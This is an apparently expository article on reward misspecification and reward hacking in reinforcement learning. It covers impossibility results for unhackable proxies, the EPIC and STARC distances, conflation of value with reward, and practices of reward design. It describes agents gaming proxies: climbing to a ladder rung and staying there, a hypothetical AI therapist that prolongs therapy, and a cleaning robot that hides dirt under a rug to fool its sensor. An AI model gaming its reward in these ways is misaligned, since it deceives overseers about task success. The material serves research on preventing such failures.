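Under the new reward, ψ(s) is the state's optimal value and −g(s,a) is the action's advantage under optimal play. The ordering of policies depends on the gaps g(s,a). It is unaffected by the choice of ψ, which amounts to potential shaping, or by the last step, which is outcome redistribution. By Skalse and Abate's theorem on policy orderings, two rewards order all policies the same way only if one set of gaps is a positive multiple of the other.

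If the courier can also stay where it is for a reward of 0, its gaps are 0 for the bridge, 2 for the road and 8 for staying. Changing them to 0, 4 and 16 keeps the ordering of policies. Changing them to 0, 8 and 2 keeps the bridge first but puts staying ahead of the road. In the textbook grid, nine squares offer four actions each, so if every square has one optimal action there are 27 positive gaps. Each can change to any other positive value without affecting which policies are optimal, but the ordering of policies stays the same only if all 27 are multiplied by the same number.

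Skalse and Abate prove that, unless a task has just one state and two actions, some rewards have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently. They expect such rewards to differ widely in most tasks.

### Two agents that miss the best policy

Suppose a new reward pays 7.98 for the road instead of 6. The bridge is still best, but its lead has shrunk from 2 to 0.02. A Boltzmann-rational courier with β = 1, choosing between the two routes, takes the bridge with probability

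1/(1 + exp(−lead)),

which falls from 88% to 50.5%. Measured by the original reward, the courier's average earnings drop from 7.76 to 7.01 per trip, although a perfect planner would lose nothing.

A small lead is also hard to detect from experience. Bringing the standard error of the bridge's average down to half the lead takes 196 crossings when the lead is 2, and 1.96 million when it is 0.02.

Now suppose the proxy swaps the rewards for the other two options, giving 0 for the road and 6 for staying at home. Crossing the bridge takes careful steering, and a courier that never learns to steer falls in half the time, so its average reward for trying the bridge is −40. Under the original reward, this courier would take the road and get 6, but under the proxy it stays at home, for which the original reward is 0.

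*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* describes a similar failure after a change in the task. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent chooses A, as the user wants, until A becomes unreachable. It then chooses C, the user's least favourite.

### What a reward inferred from data gets right

When an algorithm learns a reward from people's behaviour or judgements, the kind of data determines how much of the ordering the algorithm can recover. The table shows which changes to the reward always leave each quantity unchanged, given fixed dynamics and a single starting state. Changes to the reward for impossible transitions affect none of these quantities.

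| Quantity | Multiplying by a positive number | Potential shaping | Outcome redistribution | Other optimality-preserving changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-function | no | no | yes | no |
| Boltzmann-rational policy | no | yes | yes | no |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of runs | no | no | no | no |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | no | yes | no | no |
| Preferences between gambles over runs | yes | yes | no | no |
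| Policy ordering | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Set of optimal policies | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Data is sufficient for a purpose if every change to the reward that leaves the data the same also leaves the desired result the same. Both kinds of change that preserve the Boltzmann-rational policy also preserve the policy ordering, so a reward inferred from a noisy expert orders all policies correctly. A reward inferred from a perfect expert has the right optimal policies, but the gaps in value between optimal and suboptimal actions can be any size. Even the optimal policies are only guaranteed to be right if the expert takes each optimal action at least some of the time. If two routes are equally good and the expert always takes the same one, the data doesn't show that the other is just as good.

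The table omits error-free comparisons because they can be less informative than noisy ones. A judge who never errs ranks a safe crossing above the road and the road above a fall. The judge would give the same ranking if the penalty for a fall were 200 instead of 90, but then the bridge would be worth 5.8 and the road would be the better choice. Noisy judges reveal the sizes of the differences because they make more mistakes when two runs are close in value.

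Combining sources of data can narrow down the reward. Noisy choices between bridge and road can't rule out a reward that gives 6 for crossing and 106 for falling, but error-free comparisons can. The noisy choices in turn rule out a penalty of 200 for a fall. Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever neither of two sources determines the other, the two together leave less ambiguity than either alone.

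People don't behave exactly as the formulas assume, and this too makes the ordering harder to recover than the best policy. If an analyst believes that β is 2 when it is really 1, the inferred gaps are all half their true size, but the ordering is still correct. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong β is the only mistake about a Boltzmann-rational expert that never damages the ordering. The analyst can recover the optimal policies as long as the expert takes the optimal actions most often. If the road is really the second-best choice, an expert who takes the bridge 60% of the time, stays 30% and takes the road 10% will lead the analyst to the right best policy but the wrong second choice.

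### Reward hacking

A designer rarely knows where training will stop, so a cautious test of a proxy considers every pair of policies. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π' with

J₁(π) < J₁(π') and J₂(π) > J₂(π').

A true reward R₁ and a proxy R₂ are *unhackable* on a set of policies if no move from one policy π' to another policy π in the set raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. A reward is *trivial* if every policy in the set has the same return. A trivial proxy is always unhackable, but training cannot increase its return.

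"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot picks a fixed set of rooms.

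The second proxy also fails if the robot can choose at random. Cleaning the attic and bedroom scores 2 under both rewards. Tossing a coin between cleaning all three rooms and cleaning just the attic and kitchen averages 1.5 under the proxy and 2.5 under the true reward. Switching from the coin toss to cleaning the attic and bedroom therefore raises the proxy reward but makes the owner worse off.

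No choice of proxy avoids this. Suppose two non-trivial rewards are unhackable over all policies, including those that choose a complete plan at random before they start.

1. Some policy is best under both rewards, and some policy is worst under both.
2. Let the agent follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both expected returns rise in a straight line from their minimum to their maximum.
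3. Any other policy π has the same return as the mixture with some λ₁ under the first reward, and as the mixture with some λ₂ under the second.
4. If λ₁ and λ₂ differ, a mixture halfway between them beats π under one reward and loses to it under the other, so the rewards are hackable.
5. λ₁ and λ₂ must therefore be equal for every policy, which means that the two rewards order all policies alike.

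The first section's example, in which the proxy cuts the road's reward from 6 to 5, illustrates the fourth step. On a scale where staying is 0 and the bridge is 1, the road is at 0.75 under the true reward and 0.625 under the proxy. A policy that takes the bridge with probability 0.7 and otherwise stays is at 0.7 under both, so it is worse than the road under the true reward but better under the proxy.

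An ordinary policy chooses each action from the current state alone, so it can't act on an earlier coin toss. The proof for ordinary policies therefore uses *visit counts*, the discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. Expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the averaged reward times the visit count. Each reward thus has a direction in the space of visit counts along which its return rises fastest. If two rewards have different directions, some small change in the visit counts raises the return under one and lowers it under the other.

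The argument applies to any set of policies that allows small changes in every direction. Skalse and colleagues point out that two natural restrictions still allow such changes, so it doesn't help to consider only policies close to the best achievable return or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

### Ways out for restricted sets of policies

An agent can't make arbitrarily small changes to its policy if it must choose from a finite set, such as all deterministic policies in a finite task. Suppose the courier can only take the bridge, take the road or stay, without randomising, and the proxy raises the road's reward from 6 to 8. The bridge and road now tie and staying is still worst, so no improvement under the proxy can lower the true return. But the courier may still take the road, because the proxy no longer rewards the bridge more.

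Skalse and colleagues prove that such a proxy exists for finite sets in general by gradually changing the true reward until two policies tie, just before their ranking would reverse. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects their condition by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, a proxy that neither agrees with the true reward nor reverses it must tie them, which makes it trivial. The same paper proves a similar impossibility result for agents trained in a learned model of the world, but finds no corresponding exception for finite sets.

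A designer can also aim for a weaker guarantee. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired proxy is unhackable relative to just two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is optimal under the proxy. This guarantee covers the end of training, if training reaches the optimal policy, but none of the policies along the way.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls Skalse and colleagues' original definition "clearly too restrictive". It argues that a good definition should exclude rewards that were never reasonable proxies and specify how low the true return has to fall to count as hacking. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is strict, since it also takes into account behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return, which training is unlikely to find. A hackable proxy could therefore mislead some learner,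 but the definition doesn't establish whether it will mislead a particular one or by how much.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Measuring the possible loss requires a measure of distance between the two reward functions. A useful one first removes differences that don't affect the ordering of policies, such as scale. Simply subtracting one reward function from the other can be misleading, because doubling a reward can change its numbers enormously without affecting the ordering, while two rewards close to zero can produce opposite orderings.

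The EPIC distance, from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, removes potential shaping by replacing R with

R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')],

where the states S and S' and the action A come from distributions that the analyst chooses. If shaping raises Φ(s), both R(s,a,s') and the average reward for leaving s fall by the same amount, and the subtraction cancels them. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards and reports √((1 − ρ)/2). This removes scale as well. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

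EPIC doesn't use the dynamics, so its guarantee covers tasks the agent has never seen. Measured by R₁, the loss from following the best policy for R₂ is at most

16K‖R₁‖₂/(1 − γ) × distance,

where K is small if the transitions used to compute the distance resemble those that the optimal policies produce. The bound forces the loss towards zero as the distance shrinks, but it can be very loose. For a task with three states, two actions and γ = 0.9, sampling transitions uniformly allows K to be as large as 18. A distance of 0.01 then guarantees only that the loss is at most 29 times the norm of the reward.

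Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that this norm is the wrong measure. Giving the courier a reward of −240 for a crossing and 12,160 for a fall makes the norm huge, although the bridge's average reward is still 8. They instead compare the loss with the range of returns that different policies can achieve.

Their family of distances also removes outcome redistribution, which requires the dynamics. One version takes three steps:

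1. Choose a fixed policy and replace each reward with Σ P(s' | s,a) [R(s,a,s') + γV(s')] − V(s), which is the advantage of each action over that policy.
2. Divide the result by its overall size.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

The table applies this version to the courier, with a policy that picks among the three options at random. It uses Euclidean length for size and distance, and halves the distance so that it runs from 0 to 1. The last column gives the largest loss in true return that a switch of policy can cause without lowering the proxy return, as a share of the range from 0 to 8.

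| Proxy | Averages for bridge, road, staying | STARC distance | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 for crossing, 106 for falling | 8, 6, 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Road pays 5 | 8, 5, 0 | 0.07 | 13% |
| Road pays 7.98 | 8, 7.98, 0 | 0.12 | 25% |
| Road and staying swapped | 8, 0, 6 | 0.72 | 94% |
| All signs reversed | −8, −6, 0 | 1 | 100% |

The first four proxies all have the same best policy, but the fourth is slightly further from the true reward than an uncorrelated reward would be.

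In the table, the loss is always at least the distance and never much more than twice it. Skalse and colleagues prove that in any finite task the largest loss lies between two fixed multiples of a STARC distance, so the largest loss is small exactly when the distance is small. Any other distance with this property lies between two fixed multiples of theirs. EPIC lacks the lower bound because it can give a positive distance to rewards that rank all policies the same way.

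Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in random tasks with 32 states and four actions, the correlation with the loss between optimal policies was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD (an earlier distance that uses the dynamics) and 0.856 for STARC. In a simulated robot-arm task with continuous states, STARC had to be estimated by sampling, and noise inflated the estimates. The estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was about 0.90, although the real distance is 0. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, with a reversed reward furthest away at about 1.71.

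A small STARC distance holds only for the dynamics used to compute it, so the first proxy's distance of 0 no longer applies once the bridge is worn. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that distances are most useful when the true reward is available for comparison, which is rare outside benchmarks.

The same standardisation can help when the true reward is unknown. *Reward-robust* training looks for the policy with the best worst-case return over a set of plausible rewards. In *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) observe that a set defined by raw distance contains many rewards that differ only by shaping. In their two-action example, the possible pairs of rewards fill a square, but only the difference between the two rewards affects behaviour. The search for the worst case can therefore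 waste steps moving along diagonals where that difference stays the same. In theory, keeping one reward from each group that differs only by shaping preserves the best worst-case return, provided a convention fixes the constant that shaping adds to every return. Doing so also improved results in their experiments.

### Recent results on errors in learned rewards

Since many different rewards can train a good policy, a successful policy is poor evidence that the reward is correct. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested methods that repeatedly redesign a reward and train a policy on it. The policies improved, but the rewards got no closer to the benchmark's own reward, as measured by EPIC distance. Across tasks, the correlation between this distance and the benchmark score was −0.08 for a set of robot-arm tasks and +0.08 for a set of simulated-robot tasks. EPIC's guarantee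 allows this because it limits how much worse a policy can be only when the distance is small, so a reward at a large distance can still train a good policy.

A reward that scores success highest can still do harm if it ranks the other outcomes wrongly. *CriticHack* (2026) studied reward models that score a robot from camera images. Engineers usually check that the model separates successes from failures and that the robot succeeds more often as training goes on. Both checks passed, yet the robot also picked up the wrong object more often.

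Sharing a best policy is a weak guarantee because a common form of training keeps the new policy close to the old one. At its optimum, this training multiplies the probability of each run by an exponential of its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a robot succeeds in 20% of runs, takes the wrong object in 10% and achieves nothing in 70%, and the reward model scores these outcomes 1, 0.6 and 0. With a multiplier of exp(2 × reward), success rises to 59%, but wrong-object failures also rise to 13%, because most of the other runs score 0. With exp(10 × reward), wrong-object failures would fall below 1%. The increase in these failures comes from stopping partway towards the policy that maximises reward, so examining that policy alone would not reveal it.

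A wrong ordering can also help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses policy-gradient training and finds that outputs with mediocre reward can attract probability and hold up progress for an arbitrarily long time. Consider a courier that starts with a 1% chance of taking the bridge, 50% of taking the road and 49% of staying. For a policy that converts a score for each action into probabilities, the exact gradient changes each score in proportion to

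π(a) × advantage of a.

The average return is 3.08, so this product is 0.05 for the bridge and 1.46 for the road. The courier quickly shifts to the road, and the bridge becomes even less likely relative to the road. If a proxy gives the road a reward of 0, the product is 0.08 for the bridge and negative for the other two. The courier gets less reward at first but moves toward the best policy. In the same analysis, errors about outputs with a very low initial probability, or a low proxy reward, make almost no difference.

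*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the loss in a related problem, where an agent estimates its action values from a reward learned elsewhere. The loss is at most a constant times the error in those values. The constant grows with the planning horizon, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the factor 1/(1 − γ) by ten. It also grows when the optimal policy gives some actions a very low probability, or when the data rarely cover the situations that policy visits.

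Some errors come from the people who supply the data. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that rewards often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will lead to it. Someone who rates being on the bridge highly because it leads across may produce a reward that encourages the courier to linger there. Potential shaping would subtract the bonus when the courier moved on, but a learned reward has no such correction built in.

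### Whether reward becomes the agent's goal

All these comparisons treat a reward as a standard for ranking policies. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the researcher Alex Turner argues that this is usually the wrong way to think about reward in deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks. Turner claims that a trained agent won't come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. Turner also claims that reward changes the network, strengthening whatever computations the learning algorithm attributes the reward to, rather than expressing how good an outcome is.

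Turner's main example is a robot that gets a reward, at the press of a button, whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Its network is processing rubbish and bins when it earns the reward, so training strengthens the computations that find rubbish and bin it. If the robot later learns how the button works, it still won't have been rewarded for thinking about the button. Pressing the button would also train the robot to care about the button instead of rubbish, and a robot intent on clearing rubbish would avoid that change.

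Turner argues that training can select agents for high reward without producing agents that seek reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue fitness as such. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably accompanies it. If the goal in training is always the only red object, a robot that seeks red objects earns as much reward as one that seeks reward.

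Another objection is that some algorithms provably converge to the policy with the highest return. Turner answers that these proofs require far more exploration than a real agent can do. Exploration matters because, in the policy-gradient formula above, an action with zero probability produces no update, whatever its reward. To prevent an agent from pressing the button by accident early in training, Turner proposes keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do.

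The second claim has firmer support than the first. Shaping, which Turner cites as a counterexample to the usual view, rewards steps that have no value in themselves, and setting the road's reward to 0 trained a better courier than the accurate reward did. The first claim, a prediction about which goals large networks will learn, rests mainly on analogy. Turner accepts that agents may value reward as a secondary goal, as some people clearly do.

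The choice of algorithm also matters. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to *model-free* policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust a policy directly without learning to predict its consequences. In a reply recorded in *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer gwern argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The clearest case is an agent that plans with an explicit reward function. If a courier calculates the expected return of each route before setting out, raising the penalty for a fall from 90 to 200 makes it take the road on its next trip. A courier trained by policy gradient keeps taking the bridge until it has received enough of the new penalties to change its policy.

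## Rewarding the right action and rewarding the right result

The courier's designer can reward it for crossing the river or for choosing the right route. If the dynamics are fixed, the reward for crossing can be rewritten exactly as a reward for choosing the right route, which makes the task much easier for the agent. But the designer must first work out which route is right.

### From results to actions

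Suppose again that the courier can take the bridge, take the road or stay where it is. Its starting state has an optimal value of 8. Potential shaping with V⋆ as the potential subtracts 8 from every reward, because the run ends after one step and final states have a potential of zero. A safe crossing now gives 2, a fall −98, the road −2 and staying −8. The bridge's expected reward is 0, and each action's expected reward equals its advantage under the optimal policy.

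The benefit is clearer when rewards come later. In the earlier choice between 6 now and 8 one step later, with γ = 0.81, waiting is worth 6.48. An agent that compares only immediate rewards still takes the 6. With the rewritten reward, taking the 6 gives −0.48 and waiting gives 0, so the same agent waits.

Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano (2026), in *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this transformation for action rewards. It replaces R with

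R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s' | s,a) δ(s') − δ(s),

where δ is any function of the state. This is potential shaping averaged over the outcomes, with δ as the potential. If δ is the value function of some policy, the right-hand side is the definition of that policy's advantage. With δ = V⋆, the best action in every state therefore gets 0 and no action gets more.

Baroncini and colleagues call a task *normal* if its optimal value, V⋆, is zero in every state. They prove that a task is normal exactly when the highest reward in every state is 0. One direction holds because, if the highest reward in every state is 0, some policy can always collect 0 and no policy can do better. They also prove that the transformation can turn any reward into exactly one normal reward. The normal reward and V⋆ together determine the original reward, so normalising discards V⋆, which measures how good each state is.

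*Reward-balancing* methods, which Mustafin and collaborators introduced, use the transformation to solve tasks. They always take the action with the highest immediate reward and adjust the reward until that choice is optimal, whereas most algorithms keep the reward fixed and improve the policy. A simple version repeatedly sets δ(s) to the highest reward available in s. In the waiting example, the first round changes the reward for taking the 6 from 6 to 0 and the reward for waiting from 0 to 0.48. The second round changes them to −0.48 and 0, and the task is then normal. According to Baroncini and colleagues, one of Mustafin's methods needs no more samples than the best versions of Q-learning and can run fully in parallel.

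### What the designer has to know

A reward-balancing algorithm computes the optimal value function V⋆ itself, whereas a designer who rewards correct actions by hand has to supply that knowledge. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) studies the case in which a teacher who already knows the optimal policy and its value function writes rewards that help another agent learn faster. Designers who turn to reinforcement learning because they don't know the solution lack this knowledge.

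Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* illustrates the difference with a robot that should reach a goal square in the shortest average time. Rewards are not discounted, so a reward of −1 for every step until the goal makes the return equal to minus the time taken, which is what the designer cares about. Another reward function gives 0 for a step towards the goal and −1 for any other action. The best policy is the same, but the return is now minus the number of wrong actions.

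This second reward is close to the advantage but doesn't equal it. A step away from the goal wastes two steps, one out and one back, so its true advantage is −2. Bumping into the edge of the grid wastes one step, so its true advantage is −1. A robot that bumps into the edge three times arrives three steps late, and one that steps away twice arrives four steps late. Knox's second reward gives the first robot −3 and the second −2, so it ranks the slower robot higher.

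Knox then asks what happens if someone moves the goal, or if the designer misunderstood which actions lead to it. In a corridor of ten squares with the goal at the right-hand end, the action reward is 0 for "right" and −1 for "left". If the goal moves to the left-hand end, a robot on the fifth square is four steps away. Under the reward of −1 per step, it can retrain and learn to go left, for a return of −4. Under the action reward, going left still gives a return of −4, but walking right and pushing against the end wall for ever gives a return of 0.

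A mistaken belief about the route does similar damage. Suppose the designer thinks the quickest way to the goal is through a door, but the door is locked. The open route takes ten steps and begins by leading away from the door. A penalty of −1 per step does not depend on the designer's belief about the door, so the robot finds the open route and gets −10. With a reward for "correct" actions, the robot is penalised for leaving the locked door but not for pushing at it, so it stays there.

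Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) argue that such beliefs about a task's dynamics are often wrong, and that people's feedback reflects these misconceptions. They studied this link in a randomised trial with 211 participants, in which they first established and then altered the participants' understanding of a navigation grid.

The courier's rewritten reward is fragile because it is averaged. On the worn bridge, the shaped rewards of 2 for a crossing and −98 for a fall still lead the courier to the road, but a fixed reward of 0, their average before the bridge became worn, keeps sending it over the bridge. A designer can therefore use a potential to express an opinion about which situations are promising, at little risk. Turning that opinion into fixed scores for actions makes the agent depend on the opinion being right.

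### Learning the advantage by accident

People who give feedback may score actions without meaning to. The standard way to learn a reward from comparisons assumes that people prefer the stretch of behaviour with more reward. They may instead prefer the one with less *regret*, which measures how far its actions fall short of the best ones. If so, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that the standard method learns the optimal advantage, which scores each action against the best one available, and treats it as a reward. The paper suggests this as a possible reason the method works so well in practice even though its assumption describes people poorly.

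An exact advantage preserves the optimal policies, but a learned one is never exact. Marklund and colleagues report that in the same study's experiments, agents trained on approximate advantages did badly on a set of tasks with runs that end. One possible cause is that comparisons between stretches of equal length are unaffected by a constant added to every reward. In the corridor, the exact advantages are 0 for a step towards the goal, −1 for a bump and −2 for a step away. Adding 2 to each leaves these comparisons unchanged, but the robot now earns 1 for each bump, so a robot that keeps bumping into the wall collects more reward than one that finishes.

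### Treating means as ends

Using V⋆ as the reward is a worse mistake than using the advantage, because it rewards the agent for being in a promising state whether or not it does anything there. Marklund and colleagues measure how much of this mistake an agent can tolerate. They judge a policy by its average reward per step over an endless run. V⋆(s) is then the expected total amount by which rewards exceed the best possible average, starting from s.

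A proxy reward r̂ *conflates* reward and value if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V⋆

for some positive c, some constant k and some β above 0 and at most 1. The number β is the degree of conflation. The definition allows for c and k because neither affects the ranking of policies in an endless task. It also requires that V⋆ differ from r by more than scale and a constant.

Their example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay":

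- The *common state* has a reward of 0. Moving takes the agent to the instrumental goal with a small probability ε, and otherwise leaves it where it is.
- The *instrumental goal* has a reward of −1. Moving leads to the terminal goal.
- The *terminal goal* has a reward of M and always leads back to the common state.

Take ε = 1/15 and M = 20. An agent that always moves completes a cycle in 15 + 1 + 1 = 17 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 1.12 per step, which is the best possible. Staying in the common state earns 0. Going to the instrumental goal and staying there earns −1 per step, the worst possible.

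If the common state has a value of 0, the terminal goal has a value of 18.9 and the instrumental goal, which is one step away from it, has a value of 16.8. Mixing in 13% of the value raises the proxy reward at the instrumental goal from −1 to 1.31 and slightly lowers the one at the terminal goal, to 19.85. Cycling now averages (1.31 + 19.85)/17 = 1.24 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal gives 1.31 per step. The agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there and gets the worst possible true reward.

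The exact condition, from the longer version of Marklund and colleagues' paper, is that the instrumental goal must have a higher proxy reward than the common state and satisfy

r̂(instrumental) > [r̂(common) + ε·r̂(terminal)]/(1 + ε).

The table gives the degree of conflation above which this happens.

| Chance of leaving the common state | M = 20 | M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 15 | 12.6% | 7.2% |
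| 1 in 100 | 6.1% | 1.1% |

Marklund and colleagues prove that for any minimum degree of conflation, however slight, a large enough M and a small enough ε produce the worst policy. Both values must be extreme if the conflation is slight. With M = 20, for example, the degree of conflation needed stays above 5% however rarely the agent leaves the common state. When conflation is complete, so that V⋆ is the whole reward, any M above about 1.08 is enough if ε = 1/15.

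The agent can collect the instrumental goal's reward at every step, but each visit to the terminal goal commits it to a long wait, so it has an incentive to stay at the instrumental goal. Using the advantage as the reward removes this incentive, because the agent receives 0 for moving on and a penalty of 2.12 for every step it stays.

The same paper shows how learning from choices produces the mistake. Suppose people compare two single steps from the same state, and judge each by the reward so far plus the value of the state it leads to. The reward of the shared starting state cancels, so only the difference in value affects the choice. A learner that assumes people judge by reward alone then recovers V⋆ plus a constant. From longer stretches, it learns a mixture of reward and value. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of a robot looking for treasure. The standard model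 predicts that a person is indifferent between two stretches that both stop short of the treasure, but most people would choose the one that gets closer. To correct this, Marklund and Van Roy proposed in 2024 to include the value of the last state in the model of choice and learn reward and value separately.

The theorem applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition to be too strict for real tasks. Two warning signs they identify are a highly rewarded state that the agent can't visit often and a valuable state with a low reward that it can visit often. The video game Montezuma's Revenge has both. To finish a level, the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. In a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder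 could go wrong in the same way. If its learned reward is high for sessions in which the patient briefly resists a compulsion, and cured patients stop coming, the highest-scoring policy is to keep repeating the brief exercises without curing the patient.

### How people write rewards

Most designers choose a reward by trial and error rather than deriving it from a statement of the goal. In a survey that Knox describes, 92% of 24 experts had used trial and error for their latest reward function. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found that all eight self-driving research teams that described their process had adjusted a weighted sum by hand until the car drove acceptably. Only one of the ten papers examined in detail fully specified its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run.

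In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth and colleagues (2023) observed experts designing rewards and found that they typically based them on how good each action was in each state. The resulting rewards often specified the wrong task, because an agent maximises their total over a whole run. The study also found that designers overfit rewards to one learning algorithm and its settings, so the rewards may work less well with others.

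The Hungry-Thirsty task, a common test of reward design, shows how scoring each state separately can go wrong. Food and water are in different corners of a four-by-four grid. The agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 per step and can't eat while thirsty. The designer wants it to spend as many steps as possible without hunger, and gives 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.9 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for being thirsty. Although each score looks reasonable, the agent never eats, because staying at the water earns about 0.8 per step and walking between food and water earns at most about 0.75. The designer's scores reward not being thirsty, which is a means to eating, almost as much as they reward the goal.

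Rewarding progress causes a similar failure in driving. Knox and colleagues compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. If each stretch of road adds 1 and a crash subtracts 1, a car that covers four stretches and then crashes gets 3, and the parked car gets 0. Seven of the nine published reward functions that allowed this comparison gave the crash the higher return. Thirteen of the 19 papers in the review used shaping, for instance to keep the car near the centre of its lane. Knox and colleagues studied eight of these closely, and none kept the shaping separate from the true reward or used a method known to be safe.

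A reward that ranks single drives correctly can still give the car the wrong tolerance for risk. If a successful drive returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, a drive with a 10% chance of crashing returns 4 on average, and the car will drive rather than stay parked whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six.

### Tools for checking a reward

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure that catches this kind of error by comparing whole runs instead of single actions. A person ranks pairs of runs, or of gambles over runs, and the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* measures how well the returns agree with those rankings. Without ties, it is

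(pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement)/(all pairs).

In the driving example, a person would rank the parked car above the drive with a 10% chance of crashing. Ranking by return reverses that pair and gives the same order as the person for the other five, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Potential shaping doesn't change the coefficient in endless tasks, as long as the runs in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

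In one experiment, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two reward functions for the Hungry-Thirsty task after seeing an expert's ranking of 12 runs. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% when they also saw a coefficient measuring how closely each function's ranking matched the expert's, and 95% when they saw a plot of the rankings as well. Without the coefficient, 55% of the practitioners did no better than guessing. However, the "expert" ranking came from the task's own score, so the coefficient was based on preferences without errors, and a real expert might make some.

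Writing a reward is harder than choosing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land on a pad. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts when the designers worked without the coefficient and 63% when they had it (p = 0.042). The group without it had only five members, and its standard error of 0.20 is what one reliable reward and four useless ones would produce. Designers changed the weights 50 times on average without the coefficient and 44 times with it.

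Language models now write many reward functions, and they make similar errors. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined rewards that two automated systems, Eureka and URDP, wrote for 20 tasks with robot hands. About 21% of Eureka's rewards and 13% of URDP's gave the agent nothing useful to learn from. Another 10% of Eureka's and 5% of URDP's let the agent score highly while failing the task.

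A more detailed description of the goal may not help. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) found that rewards written from an extremely detailed description were often no better aligned than rewards written with no description at all. Their alternative method uses language models to list measurable features, such as the number of critically ill people in a pandemic. It then collects preferences between imagined runs that differ in at most two features, and uses them to learn the weights. In simulations of pandemic policy, insulin dosing and motorway driving, the resulting rewards matched the true ones more closely. Each question concerns the totals for a whole run, so the judge has less reason to let hopes about what comes next affect the answer.

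### A robot that hides the dirt

Rewarding results has its own weakness, because someone has to measure the result and can get it wrong. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a task where the measurement error is known exactly. A robot on a five-by-five grid has 40 steps to deal with four pieces of dirt, which it can carry one at a time to a bin or cover with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the squares that don't look dirty. The true reward counts the pieces delivered to the bin.

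| Policy | Final sensor score (at most 24) | Pieces delivered (at most 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand, covers dirt | 24.0 | 0 |
| Written by hand, delivers dirt | 23.9 | 3.6 |
| Trained on the sensor alone | 23 | 0 |
| Trained with a penalty | 23 | 2 |

The figures for the hand-written policies are averages over 20 layouts, while each figure for a trained policy comes from a single run on one layout.

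The penalty applies whenever the robot covers a piece of dirt, and at the end of a run if it is still carrying one. Every piece that the robot deals with raises the sensor score by 1, and the robot has then delivered it, covered it or failed to deliver it in time. Adding these up gives an exact identity for every run:

gain in sensor score = pieces delivered + number of penalties.

Subtracting λ for each penalty therefore turns the total into the number delivered plus (1 − λ) times the number of penalties. With λ = 1, the robot would train on the number delivered, without anyone having to measure it. Osei used λ = 2, so hiding dirt lowers the total. If the designer instead stops the robot after K penalties, the number delivered is at least the gain in sensor score minus K.

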